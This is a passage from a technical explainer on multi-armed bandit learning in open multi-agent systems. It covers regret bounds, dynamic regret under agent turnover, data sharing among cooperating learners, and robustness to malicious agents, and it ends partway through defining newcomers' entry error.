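# Bandit learning when agents arrive and depart: regret, incentives and the limits of standard models

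## What is a bandit problem, and what makes a system open?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the outcome of the option it picked. The name comes from slot machines, also called one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of identical-looking machines can find out which one pays best only by playing them. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and sellers use them to set prices.

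Most of the theory concerns a single learner or a group whose membership never changes. Real groups change as shops open and close, radio devices switch on and off, and people stop using apps. This raises the questions of how much reward a changing group loses while it learns, and whether participants who will soon leave have any reason to explore, report honestly or take part at all.

### A clinic with two treatments

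Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%, but the clinic does not know these rates. It treats 1,000 patients and sees each result before choosing a treatment for the next patient. If it knew the rates, it would always use A and could expect 600 recoveries. Alternating between the treatments would give an expected 550, and the difference of 50 recoveries is the clinic's regret.

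In the general model there are K arms (here the treatments) and T rounds (here the patients), and T is called the horizon. Each pick of an arm yields a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.1. Regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms picked over all T rounds, which is how much more mean reward the learner would have collected by always picking the best arm.

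The difficulty is dividing rounds between exploring, which means trying arms to learn about them, and exploiting, which means using the arm that looks best. A clinic that tries each treatment once and from then on follows the better average can get stuck with the worse treatment. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails its first patient while B cures one. A's average is then zero and B's always stays above zero, so the clinic never tries A again. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.02 T. Alternating between the treatments forever gives an expected regret of 0.05 T. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, and the first aim of bandit theory is regret that grows more slowly than T.

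One remedy is to test every arm a set number of times, then play only the arm with the highest average reward. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that with a well-chosen testing period this reduces regret to order T^(2/3), up to factors in K and log T. This method still wastes rounds because it tests poor arms as often as promising ones.

### The UCB rule and its two guarantees

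The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, lets the results decide how much testing each arm gets. The learner tries every arm once and afterwards always picks the arm with the highest value of

UCB(a) = m(a) + √(2 log T / n(a)),

where m(a) is the average reward from arm a so far, n(a) is the number of times the learner has picked it, and log is the natural logarithm. An arm can score high because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it. Either is a reason to pick it.

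To see why this works, let r(a) be the square-root term. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that all the averages stay within r(a) of the true means in all rounds, except with a negligible probability of at most 2/T². Now suppose the learner picks a worse arm a.

- The score of a is at most its true mean plus 2r(a).
- The score of the best arm is at least its own true mean.
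- Since a had the higher score, its gap Δ is at most 2r(a) = 2√(2 log T / n(a)).
- Rearranging gives n(a) ≤ 8 log T / Δ².

So the learner picks arm a at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. Each pick adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 8 log T / Δ in total. For a fixed gap, regret is of order log T. With a million patients, the clinic would use treatment B at most about 11,000 times and lose at most about 1,100 recoveries, compared with 50,000 if it alternated treatments. With only 1,000 patients, the formula allows 5,500 uses of B, more than there are patients, so the bound is uninformative. Logarithmic bounds are informative only over long horizons, which matters when agents stay briefly.

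The expression log T / Δ also grows without bound as the gap shrinks, although confusing two nearly equal arms does little harm. We can get a bound that holds for any gaps by choosing a threshold ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, and the other arms add at most about K log T / ε. Balancing the two gives a regret bound of order √(KT log T). Slivkins proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some set of arms. The hard cases have gaps of about √(K/T), just too small to detect in the time available. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same pair of guarantees for UCB and describes the worst-case one as optimal up to logarithmic factors. The two benchmarks for what follows are therefore log T for a fixed gap and √(KT) in the worst case.

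### Many learners, fixed membership

The clinic's patients come and go, but this doesn't affect the analysis. Each patient is an independent draw from the same population, so treatment A stays better by the same margin, and the clinic, which does the learning, never leaves. Turnover matters when the agents who come and go hold their own data, have different rewards or make their own choices.

The usual first step beyond a single learner is a closed system, in which the same M agents face the same K arms throughout. The agents can share their observations, and they aim to minimize group regret, the sum of their individual regrets. *On-Demand Communication for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) studies a version in which agents act at irregular times and do not know how many decisions they will make. Even an agent that has been inactive for a long time remains a member and still receives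 messages.

Sharing reduces regret because the agents do not have to repeat each other's experiments. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) describes a family of algorithms that divide the K arms among n agents, so that each explores about K/n of them. Eventually the agent exploring the best arm recognises it and recommends it to its neighbours, who pass it on. Every agent then plays only that arm and its own share, and its long-run regret falls from order K log T / Δ to about (K/n) log T / Δ. In *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) let agents use different subsets of the arms and still prove regret of order log T divided by the relevant gap, summed over the arms.

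The single-learner benchmarks still apply when agents cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit Regret Complexity and Optimality*, Xu and Klabjan prove that well-connected groups face lower bounds of order log T with a gap and √T without one. They also show that regret can be forced to grow linearly when the communication network is disconnected.

Much of this depends on fixed membership. If the agent in charge of the best arm leaves before recommending it to anyone, no other agent is responsible for testing it.

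### Open systems

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how artificial agents predict one another's behaviour, describes an open system as one that agents may enter and leave at any time, without necessarily telling the others. In a closed system, the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together. Almost all the work the survey covers assumed a closed system.

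*Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) defines the active population in round t as the set of agents present in that round, and M_t as its size. Arrivals are agents who are present now but were absent in the previous round, and departures are agents who were present then but are absent now. If agents 1, 2 and 3 are active in one round and agents 2, 3 and 4 in the next, one agent has arrived and one has departed, but M_t is still three. Population size alone is therefore a poor measure of turnover. Where agents' rewards differ, such a swap can also change which arm is best for the group, so Xu measures dynamic regret against the best arm for the agents present in each round.

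The effect of a departure depends on the agent's role. Some agents are learners who pool their observations. Xu's examples include store branches that open and close. One can imagine each branch trying out shelf layouts and reporting its sales to the rest of the chain. When a branch closes, the chain loses a source of future data, and that branch's sales no longer count towards the total. A new branch adds data and sales, but its customers may differ from those the chain has learned about.

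Agents may instead compete for the arms. *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits* (Trinh and Combes, 2021) is motivated by radio networks, where the arms are channels. Two devices that choose the same channel in the same round collide, and both get nothing. The best outcome spreads M players over the M best channels, one to each channel. A departure frees a channel for another player, while an arrival can disrupt players who had settled. The players in this model do not know how many others there are.

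On a video service, the agents are users, and the platform chooses the arms for them. The usual bandit model of recommendation assumes that a user stays for the whole horizon. Yang, Liu and Ying point out in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* that on TikTok, or on the teaching platform ALEKS, the time a user spends depends on how engaging the recommendations are. If the platform makes a poor recommendation in order to explore, it can therefore lose the user's later visits as well as the present one.

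Finally, agents may decide for themselves and care only about their own reward. Advertisers who bid in online auctions are the standard example. Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) observe in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* that a single auction is worth between a few cents and a few dollars, so a bidder who expects to take part in many of them can afford to experiment. Someone who acts only once has no such reason to experiment. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) explain in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* that each agent wants to exploit what is already known and would prefer that earlier agents had explored. A planner can recommend an arm to such agents but cannot make them choose it.

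In another family of models, the arms appear or leave. In *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues), up to one new arm arrives each round, like new answers on a question-and-answer site. In *On Multi-Armed Bandit with Impatient Arms* (Shao and Fang, 2024), an arm leaves if the algorithm keeps neglecting it. The learner in these models has to cope with a changing set of arms, whereas in an open system the arms stay the same and the agents change.

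### Models of arrival and departure

In the simplest arrival model, agent t arrives in round t, acts once and leaves for good. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) traces this model, for the problem of persuading selfish agents to explore, to a 2014 paper by Kremer and colleagues. M_t is always one, even though the agent is replaced every round. Learning across rounds therefore depends on something that outlasts the agents, such as the planner's records.

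Lykouris and colleagues allow longer stays. Their game always has n players. After each round, every player leaves with probability p, independently of the others, and a newcomer takes the empty place. A player stays for 1/p rounds on average, and about np players are new in each round. With 1,000 players and p = 0.01, the average stay is 100 rounds and about ten players are new in each round. Only about one round in 23,000 would pass with no change, so players cannot wait for a period without turnover in which to learn. The newcomers can be any players, including ones chosen to make the learners' task as hard as possible.

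Under Poisson dynamics the size of the population varies too. The numbers of arrivals and departures in each round follow Poisson distributions with means λ_A and λ_D, with departures capped at the number of agents present. Setting both means to zero gives the closed system. If λ_A is 3 and λ_D is 2, a population of 50 grows to around 1,050 in 1,000 rounds. Departures do not rise with the population in this model, although they would if each agent left with a fixed probability. The share of agents leaving each round therefore falls from about 4% at the start to about 0.2% at the end. This is convenient for a learner, but not every real platform will have this property. *Open Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Applications in Permissionless Blockchain* (Xu and Klabjan, 2026) studies cooperating learners who arrive and depart by random processes of this kind, and assumes that an arm has the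 same mean reward for every agent.

Some models restrict departures but not arrivals. Trinh and Combes describe earlier work on competing players who may enter but never leave, or may leave only after a certain time. They then run experiments in which players can enter and leave at any time.

Xu's model is the most permissive. It allows any pattern of arrivals and departures, provided that at least one agent is present in each round, so Poisson dynamics are a special case. A guarantee for this model therefore has to depend on how many agents actually arrived, how long they stayed, and how much they knew on entering, rather than on average arrival rates.

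The models also differ in why agents leave. Lykouris and colleagues treat departures as churn caused by factors outside the game. This is reasonable for an advertiser whose campaign has ended, but much less so for a viewer who closes a video app out of boredom, because the platform's choice of arm caused the departure.

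## Why does a changing population break the standard definition of regret?

Regret, as defined for the clinic, compares a learner with the best fixed arm. The same arm stays best throughout in a closed system, but in an open system an arrival or departure can change which arm is best for the group, even when each agent's mean rewards stay constant. A learner can then earn more than the best fixed arm, so the comparison no longer measures how much reward the learner has lost.

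### How an arrival changes the best arm

Suppose a chain of three shops uses one shelf layout, A or B, in all its shops each day. Two shops each have a mean daily reward of 0.6 with A and 0.5 with B. The third has 0.5 with A and 0.6 with B. The chain's total is 1.7 a day with A and 1.6 with B, so A is better. After 100 days a fourth shop opens, with a mean daily reward of 0.2 with A and 0.9 with B. The total becomes 1.9 with A and 2.5 with B, so B is now better, although nothing has changed at the first three shops.

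| Policy | First 100 days | Next 100 days | Total | Regret against best fixed arm | Regret against best arm each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 170 | 190 | 360 | 50 | 60 |
| Always B | 160 | 250 | 410 | 0 | 10 |
| A, then B | 170 | 250 | 420 | −10 | 0 |

Over the 200 days, the best fixed layout is B. A manager who switches from A to B when the fourth shop opens earns 10 more than one who always uses B, so their regret is −10. More seriously, a manager who always uses B has zero regret by this measure, despite earning 10 less than they would by switching. If the fourth shop kept opening and closing every 100 days, always using B would lose 10 in every 200 days, or T/20 over the whole horizon. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the difference in reward between playing the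 best fixed arm and playing the best arm in each round can grow linearly with T.

The fourth shop puts B ahead because it prefers B by 0.7, while A led by only 0.1. Since mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, one newcomer can shift the difference between two arms' totals by at most 1. If 1,000 agents prefer A by 0.01 on average, A leads by 10, and overturning that lead would take more than ten newcomers.

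The same thing happens outside bandit problems. *Optimization and Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents who jointly minimize the sum of their costs, and notes that the solution changes as agents come and go, even if each agent's cost function stays constant.

### Dynamic regret and the stability indicator

Xu defines an arm's aggregate reward as the sum of its mean rewards over the agents who are present:

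V_t(i) = Σ μ_m(i), summed over the agents m active in round t,

where μ_m(i) is agent m's mean reward from arm i. The best arm in round t, written i*_t, is the one with the highest V_t(i). If all agents choose the same arm a_t, the total dynamic regret is

R_T = Σ_t [V_t(i*_t) − V_t(a_t)].

The per-agent version divides each round's term by M_t, the number of agents present. Always using layout A has a total dynamic regret of 60 but a per-agent regret of 15, because each of the four shops loses an average of 0.15 a day for 100 days. Total regret gives more weight to rounds with many agents, so the two measures can grow at different rates if the population grows.

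When agents choose different arms, Xu scores each choice by the arm's average reward across the population, not by the agent's own reward. Before the fourth shop opens, the third shop does better with B. If it used B while the other two used A, the chain would earn 1.8 a day instead of 1.7, yet regret would rise under Xu's definition. The definition therefore suits a group looking for one arm that serves everyone, but it measures personalized choices poorly. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) similarly distinguishes effective regret, based on the losses agents incur, from collective regret, in which each agent's choices are evaluated by the group's objective.

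The stability indicator S_t equals 1 if the best arm i*_t is the same as i*_{t−1}, and 0 otherwise. In the shop example it is 0 only on day 101. In a closed system it is always 1. It is also always 1 in an open system whose agents all have the same mean rewards, even with heavy turnover, because V_t(i) is then M_t times a constant for each arm i, so the order of the arms cannot change.

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization in Open Networks via Dual Averaging*, keep a fixed benchmark, though they accept that an open system generally has no objective that stays the same over time. They compare their algorithm with the single action that would have been best overall, with each agent weighted by how long it was present. For the shops, this benchmark is B's 410. It makes sense when the goal is one final answer, as when a changing cluster of servers trains a single model, but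 it is too weak for a group that can change its choice every round.

Dynamic regret can have the opposite fault. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example in which one arm has a mean of 0.8 and the other has a mean of 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose the second arm's mean changes because a new visitor arrives each round, and half of all visitors like that arm. A benchmark that picks the better arm for each visitor earns 0.9 per round on average. A learner that cannot tell visitors apart can average at most 0.8, so even the best such learner has a dynamic regret of 0.1T over T rounds. Linear dynamic regret can therefore result from missing information rather than poor learning. The gap would disappear if visitors could report their tastes on arrival.

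### How turnover differs from drifting rewards

A large literature studies non-stationary bandits, in which the arms' mean rewards change over time for reasons outside the learner's control. Besbes and colleagues limit this change with a variation budget, which caps the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean in each round. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, instead assume a hidden state that evolves at random and that the learner cannot influence.

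A learner in such a setting has to decide how much of its past data to use. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. More observations reduce the noise in an estimate, but older ones may be out of date.

Turnover differs from outside drift because the agents who stay have the same mean rewards as before. When the fourth shop opens, the manager can see the change, and what the manager has learned about the first three shops is still true. If the manager already knows that A leads by 0.1, the manager only needs to learn whether the new shop prefers B by more than that. If the shop later closes, the manager can return to A without any new experiments. A learner facing outside drift would have to detect the change from the rewards alone and then learn again.

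The drawback is that data on the old shops may not help the learner estimate the new one's rewards. Xu calls the change in an open system endogenous because it comes from the population itself, though the learner need not cause the arrivals. Xu measures the difficulty of this change by how inaccurate the newcomers' initial estimates are. Min and Russo use the entropy rate of the sequence of best arms, which measures how unpredictable that sequence is per round. They study Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is currently best, given the data so far. If the best arm lasts τ rounds on average, Thompson sampling's regret per round is at most of order √(K/τ), up to logarithmic factors, and for some problems no rule can do better than order √(K/τ). This is the usual worst-case rate with τ in place of the horizon.

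In their simulations with two arms, shocks to individual arms had a large effect on regret, while shocks that moved both arms together had little. A newcomer who adds the same amount to every arm's total is similarly harmless, because the differences between the arms stay the same.

### When results on drifting rewards carry over

If all agents play the same arm i in round t and pool their rewards, their average reward lies between 0 and 1 and has mean V_t(i)/M_t. A group that does this in every round resembles a single learner facing arms whose mean rewards change over time. Existing bounds for non-stationary bandits therefore apply to per-agent dynamic regret, provided that arrivals and departures do not depend on the learner's choices.

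The most useful of these bounds depend only on changes of the best arm. Let J be the number of such changes, which is the number of rounds with S_t = 0. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) and, independently, *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) prove that regret of order √((J+1)KT) is possible, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing J in advance. The second paper's algorithm drops arms that have proved worse, occasionally retests them, and restarts once it has dropped every arm. Thousands of agents can come and go without raising this bound if the same arm stays best.

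Suk and Kpotufe also ignore changes of the best arm that add little regret. They treat an arm as safe until its regret over some stretch of n rounds reaches about √(Kn), and a learner needs to start again only when no safe arm is left. In the shop example, B trails by an average of 0.033 per shop for 100 days, which adds up to a regret of 3.3, while the threshold is √200, or about 14. B stays safe, so the arrival of the fourth shop does not require a restart. B would have to trail by that much for 1,800 days before it stopped being safe.

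Variation budgets give a less favourable result. Besbes and colleagues show that with a budget of v, the best achievable regret is of order (Kv)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. Replacing one of M agents changes an arm's average reward by at most 1/M. With one replacement per round, the budget can therefore be as large as T/M, which gives a bound of order (K/M)^(1/3) T. This bound shrinks as M increases, but it remains linear in T unless M grows with T.

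All these bounds come from treating the group as a single learner and ignoring which agent produced each reward. A method that keeps separate records for each agent can use the advantages described above, such as returning to A as soon as the fourth shop closes.

It also matters whether turnover depends on the learner's choices. The best regret rate against a fixed arm is √(KT), and the best rate against a changing one is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of changes. In *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, Qian and Wei (2026) show that one algorithm can achieve both rates if the changes are independent of the learner's behaviour, rewards are free of noise and the learner knows the number of changes. No algorithm can achieve both against an opponent who reacts to the learner. Such an opponent can improve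 an arm the learner rarely tries, then make it bad again as soon as the learner discovers the improvement. Viewers who leave a video service after a poor recommendation also react to the learner, though not to mislead it, so a guarantee that assumes independent changes does not cover them.

### When turnover makes linear regret unavoidable

If turnover is fast enough, regret can be linear even when the benchmark changes with the population. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, study players who compete for arms without communication or a central controller. Their benchmark assigns one player to each of the N best arms in a round with N players, so it changes as players enter and leave. They point out that if players may enter or leave in every round, it is possible that nobody stays long enough to learn which arms are good, in which case any algorithm has linear regret.

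Suppose that each round has one player, who is replaced by a new player in the next. There are two arms with mean rewards 0.6 and 0.5, and no player knows which is which. If a newcomer picks arm 1 with probability p, the expected loss is 0.1p if arm 1 is the worse arm and 0.1(1 − p) if arm 2 is. These add up to 0.1 for any p. Over T rounds, the losses in the two cases add up to 0.1T, so in at least one case the players' total expected loss is at least 0.05T.

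Total loss can still grow linearly in T when players stay somewhat longer. By the worst-case bound for a single learner, a player who stays for L rounds and learns only from its own rewards can lose on the order of √(KL). A succession of T/L such players can therefore lose on the order of T√(K/L). For any fixed L, this is a loss per round of order √(K/L), which falls as stays get longer but does not shrink as T grows.

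The argument depends on two assumptions:

- **No shared information.** Nothing that a player learns reaches the players who come later. The clinic also sees a new patient in every round, but its regret is only logarithmic because it keeps records.
- **Unrestricted turnover.** The number of entries can grow in proportion to T. Rosenski and colleagues avoid linear regret by requiring total entries and exits to grow more slowly than T, which is the condition their Dynamic Musical Chairs algorithm relies on.

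The argument holds even when players do not collide and have the same rewards, as in the example. If rewards differ, sharing information may not be enough, because records of past agents do not help with a newcomer whose mean rewards are unrelated to theirs. Xu proves lower bounds for such cases that grow with the newcomers' entry errors.

*Random Coordinate Descent for Resource Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) similarly concludes that sublinear regret is impossible for agents with different cost functions when replacements follow no regular pattern. It also questions whether regret is the right measure for such a system, since regret adds up errors from the first round, while an agent's past information disappears when that agent leaves. It instead judges an algorithm by how close it stays to the best solution for the agents currently present.

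## How much does turnover cost when all agents face the same rewards?

When an arm has the same mean reward for every agent, the best arm stays the same whoever is present, and an observation is equally useful to everyone. How much turnover adds to regret then depends on whether departing agents take their data with them and whether newcomers have to choose before they can see anyone else's.

### What inherited data are worth

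Suppose a hundred agents face the same ten arms one after another, each for 10,000 rounds, making a million rounds in total. If each agent starts afresh, its worst-case regret is about √(10 × 10,000), or 316, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the agents' combined regret is about 31,600. If each agent passes all its data to the next, the sequence behaves like a single learner with a horizon of a million rounds, and the total is about √(10 × 1,000,000), or 3,160.

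For stays of L rounds the comparison is:

- starting afresh: T√(K/L), as derived earlier
- inheriting all data: √(KT)
- ratio: √(T/L)

The number of arms cancels out, and T/L is the number of agents, so the ratio that measures the advantage of inheriting is the square root of the number of agents. If each agent stayed only 100 rounds, there would be 10,000 agents and the ratio would be 100 instead of 10.

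Inheritance helps more when the gaps are large enough for each agent to find the best arm during its stay. Without inheritance, every agent repeats the whole search, and each worse arm adds about log L / Δ to that agent's regret. Agents who inherit a settled answer have almost nothing left to learn, so with inheritance each worse arm adds only about log T / Δ across all agents. Total regret is therefore higher without inheritance by a factor of (T/L) × (log L / log T), or about 67 in the example.

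A departing agent can easily pass on its data. The UCB rule uses only an average and a count for each arm, so with ten arms a newcomer needs 20 numbers to continue exactly where the last agent stopped. But the two agents must overlap in time, or someone must keep a record.

### Pooling data among agents who are present together

Now suppose that M agents act in every round and share all their results before the next. Let n(a) count everyone's picks of arm a. By the argument used for the clinic, no agent picks a worse arm once its pooled count exceeds 8 log T / Δ². All M agents may pick it in the round when the count passes that limit, which adds at most M picks. The arm therefore contributes at most

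8 log T / Δ + MΔ

to the regret of the whole group. If the agents learned separately, the bound would be M × 8 log T / Δ. With 100 agents, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, the pooled bound is about 747 and the separate one about 73,700.

*Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) describes the centralized version, in which a server collects and redistributes the agents' information every round. Regret is then of order log T, as for a single learner. Yang and colleagues show that even if some agents cannot use every arm, the agents can achieve optimal regret that does not depend on how many of them there are.

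The term MΔ remains because the initial agents have to choose before any data exist, so sharing cannot reduce their loss in the first round. Like the earlier players who each stayed for one round, the M_0 initial agents do not know which of two arms is better, so their total loss in that round can be at least M_0Δ/2 however they choose. For 100,000 agents and a gap of 0.1, that is 5,000, several times what the group loses afterwards by testing the worse arm.

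### Poisson arrivals and departures

Xu and Klabjan study such a group when it is open, with agents arriving and departing at random. As Xu points out, most earlier work on open systems drew the active agents from a fixed, finite pool. If only 500 radio devices exist, at most 500 agents ever have to start learning, however often they switch on and off. Under the Poisson dynamics described earlier, the number of newcomers has no such limit and can grow in proportion to T.

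The algorithm is a form of UCB with one rule for existing agents and another for newcomers. Existing agents can average all their results for each arm because all agents face the same rewards and every agent can communicate with every other. A newcomer fetches or inherits these combined estimates on arrival, so it does not have to test the arms again.

Xu and Klabjan prove that group regret is at most of the order of the largest of three terms:

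M_0, log T, and (log T)² / M_0,

where the last term applies only if there is turnover. They compare this with a naive bound of (M_0 + T) log T. At a constant arrival rate, the number of agents who ever take part is of order M_0 + T, and the naive bound allows each of them a regret of log T.

For a million rounds, and leaving out constants, the bounds are:

| Initial agents M_0 | Closed system | With turnover | Naive bound with turnover |
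|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 191 | 13.8 million |
| 5 | 14 | 38 | 13.8 million |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 13.8 million |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 13.8 million |

These figures show only how the bounds scale, not what losses to expect. With turnover, log T is the geometric mean of the other two terms, so it never exceeds both. If M_0 is above log T, the first term is the largest and turnover changes the bound by at most a constant factor. Turnover raises the order of the bound only when the initial group is very small, with fewer than log T agents.

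The lower bounds apply to consistent algorithms, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. This excludes rules such as always picking arm 1, which has no regret when arm 1 is best. Xu and Klabjan prove that every consistent algorithm has regret of at least order log T and at least order M_0. Their algorithm is therefore optimal, up to constants, when M_0 is at least log T. For a single initial agent, the upper bound of 191 in the table is well above a lower bound of 14.

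They also prove stronger lower bounds, of order log T + M_0 or (log T)², for a narrower class of algorithms that includes their own. Where the squared bound holds, a better analysis of their algorithm could not remove the square, though an algorithm outside the class might still do better.

Population growth is one possible source of the squared logarithm. Suppose everyone tests arms for the first τ rounds while λ_A new agents arrive in each round and none leave. The newcomers make about λ_A τ²/2 choices in those rounds. If τ is of order log T, that number is of order (log T)². Xu obtains a squared logarithm this way in a related model.

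But newcomers also collect data, so the testing period need not be that long. Xu's condition for identifying the best arm requires (8/Δ²) × log(2K/δ) observations of each arm, where δ is the permitted probability of error. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and an error probability of one in a million, this is about 13,450 observations per arm, or 134,500 in all. A fixed group of 50 agents would need about 2,690 rounds, but only about 283 if three more agents joined each round. The number of tests, and so the regret from testing, is about the same in both cases.

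Once growth dominates, τ is of order √(K log(K/δ) / (λ_A Δ²)), so λ_A τ² is of order K log(K/δ) / Δ², which contains a single logarithm even when δ is as small as 1/T. The squared logarithm therefore appears avoidable if agents share everything immediately and stop testing as soon as they have enough data. It arises when the testing period does not get shorter as the population grows.

When all agents face the same rewards, a departure mainly slows testing. An agent that leaves supplies no more data, but the others keep everything it has already shared. The group loses its knowledge only if everyone leaves before a newcomer arrives and nobody has stored the estimates elsewhere.

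### Delayed and partial sharing

In practice results may arrive late. If they reach the other agents d rounds after the choice, an agent's count for an arm can be missing up to Md recent picks. The group may then pick a worse arm up to M(d + 1) times beyond the usual limit, and the bound becomes

8 log T / Δ + M(d + 1)Δ.

For the 100 agents above, a delay of 20 rounds raises the regret bound from 747 to about 947. The extra regret does not grow with the horizon, so delay matters little in a long-lived group.

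Turnover matters more when agents leave before they have reported. Suppose each agent sends a batch of results every 50 rounds. An agent that stays for about 1,000 rounds leaves with an average of 25 rounds of unsent results, or 2.5% of its data, which the others can easily replace. An agent that stays for 40 rounds never reports, so the group learns nothing from it, though it can still use what others have learned.

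Unreliable links have a similar effect. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed group in which each link works with probability p in each round, independently of the others. Information can cross the network over time even if the network is never fully connected in any one round. A link takes 1/p rounds on average to come up. If agents could leave and p were 0.1, an agent who had one neighbour and stayed for five rounds would have a 59% chance of leaving without making contact, compared with about 0.5% for an agent who stayed for 50.

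Sharing can also be partial because some agents are never in contact. *Cooperative Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2021) measures the effect on regret when agents become active at random times, without assuming that losses follow fixed distributions. With bandit feedback, the regret bound depends on K times the independence number of the communication network, which is the largest number of agents of whom no two can communicate. If 100 agents form ten clusters and communicate freely within a cluster but never outside it, the independence number is ten, and the group learns about as well as ten separate learners. A matching lower bound holds for any strategy the agents use, even if they know the whole network.

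When all agents face the same rewards, separate clusters are wasteful, but each can still find the best arm from its own data. Xu and Klabjan's linear lower bound on regret for disconnected networks therefore cannot apply. It requires rewards that differ across agents, so that a cluster cannot tell from its own data which arm is best for everyone.

The same work on feedback graphs shows that the value of a message depends on what the recipient can already see. Under full information, two agents who are active together learn nothing from each other, because each sees the outcome of every action. But inactive agents benefit, since they can update their estimates without risking a loss. With bandit feedback, active agents benefit too, because they may have tried different arms.

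However, an inactive agent is in a much better position than a newcomer because it has been receiving messages all along. Results on asynchronous agents therefore carry over to open systems only if someone gives newcomers the accumulated estimates. Changing networks are also largely unexplored in some related models. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (2026), which covers networks where messages may travel in only one direction, leaves both asynchronous communication and dynamic networks to future work.

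### Malicious entrants

Pooling also depends on agents reporting what they saw. Some may withhold data out of self-interest, and others may send false data to do damage. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) considers n honest agents, who recommend the arm they believe is best, and m malicious ones, who may recommend any arm. A single malicious agent was enough to remove the guaranteed benefit of collaboration from earlier algorithms.

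Honest agents can limit the harm from malicious ones by ignoring agents whose recommendations turn out badly. If all agents can communicate with each other, each honest agent's regret is then of order (m + K/n) log T / Δ, compared with K log T / Δ for an agent working alone. With K = 100 arms, n = 50 honest agents and m = 5 malicious ones, the factor multiplying log T / Δ falls from 100 to 7.

This result assumes fixed membership, so honest agents have to identify each malicious agent only once. If one new malicious agent joined every 1,000 rounds, 1,000 would have joined after a million rounds. A bound that included them all would be worse than the bound for learning alone.

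Blockchains offer one way to check what agents report. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, and whose earlier entries nobody can alter. It is permissioned if the set of participants is fixed, and permissionless if anyone may join. Xu and Klabjan (2024), in *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, design a mechanism for the permissioned case. Each round has the following steps:

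1. Each participant chooses an arm and sends its signed reward estimates to a selected group of validators.
2. The validators combine the estimates and check whether a majority of them agree on the result.
3. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, verifies the result.
4. If the contract approves it, the participants receive their rewards and update their estimates. Otherwise nobody receives a reward in that round.

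Because of the last step, an attack on the checking process can make honest participants lose rewards as well as accuracy. The mechanism also adjusts payments when the combined estimates depend on a malicious participant's data. Honest participants incur a cost, and the malicious one receives a payment that it learns of only at the end. The payment is meant to encourage malicious participants to share information, so that others can identify them sooner. The cost gives honest participants a reason to filter out bad data. In a permissionless system, paying malicious participants could attract more of them.

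Under these rules, honest participants have regret of at most order log T. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the proportion of honest participants, the size of the costs and how the mechanism selects validators. The validators use digital signatures to reach agreement, so the guarantee does not require the two-thirds majority that many blockchain protocols use.

Xu and Klabjan (2026) extend the problem to a permissionless blockchain, where agents are honest if they comply with the mechanism and malicious if they don't. They also prove upper and lower regret bounds for this setting.

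It is harder to guarantee a limit on the proportion of malicious agents when anyone can join. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* studies agents who may send arbitrarily wrong estimates, for example to manipulate a recommender system. According to Xu and Klabjan's 2024 account, collaboration in this setting improves performance if at least two thirds of each agent's neighbours are honest in every round, and worsens it otherwise. A group of 90 honest and 10 malicious agents meets that condition, but would no longer meet it if 36 more malicious agents joined or 71 honest ones left.

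## How much does turnover cost when agents' rewards differ?

When agents have different rewards, one agent's data can mislead another. In Xu and Klabjan's model, every agent faced the same rewards, so newcomers could adopt the group's estimates. Xu drops that assumption, so the regret added by turnover depends on how well the group can predict each newcomer's rewards and how long the newcomer stays.

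### Entry error

Every agent in Xu's model enters with an estimate of its own mean reward from each arm. The estimate may come from earlier training, from other agents' records or from a guess. The entry error of agent m is the largest mistake in these estimates:

P_m = max |estimate of μ_m(i) − μ_m(i)|, taken over all arms i.

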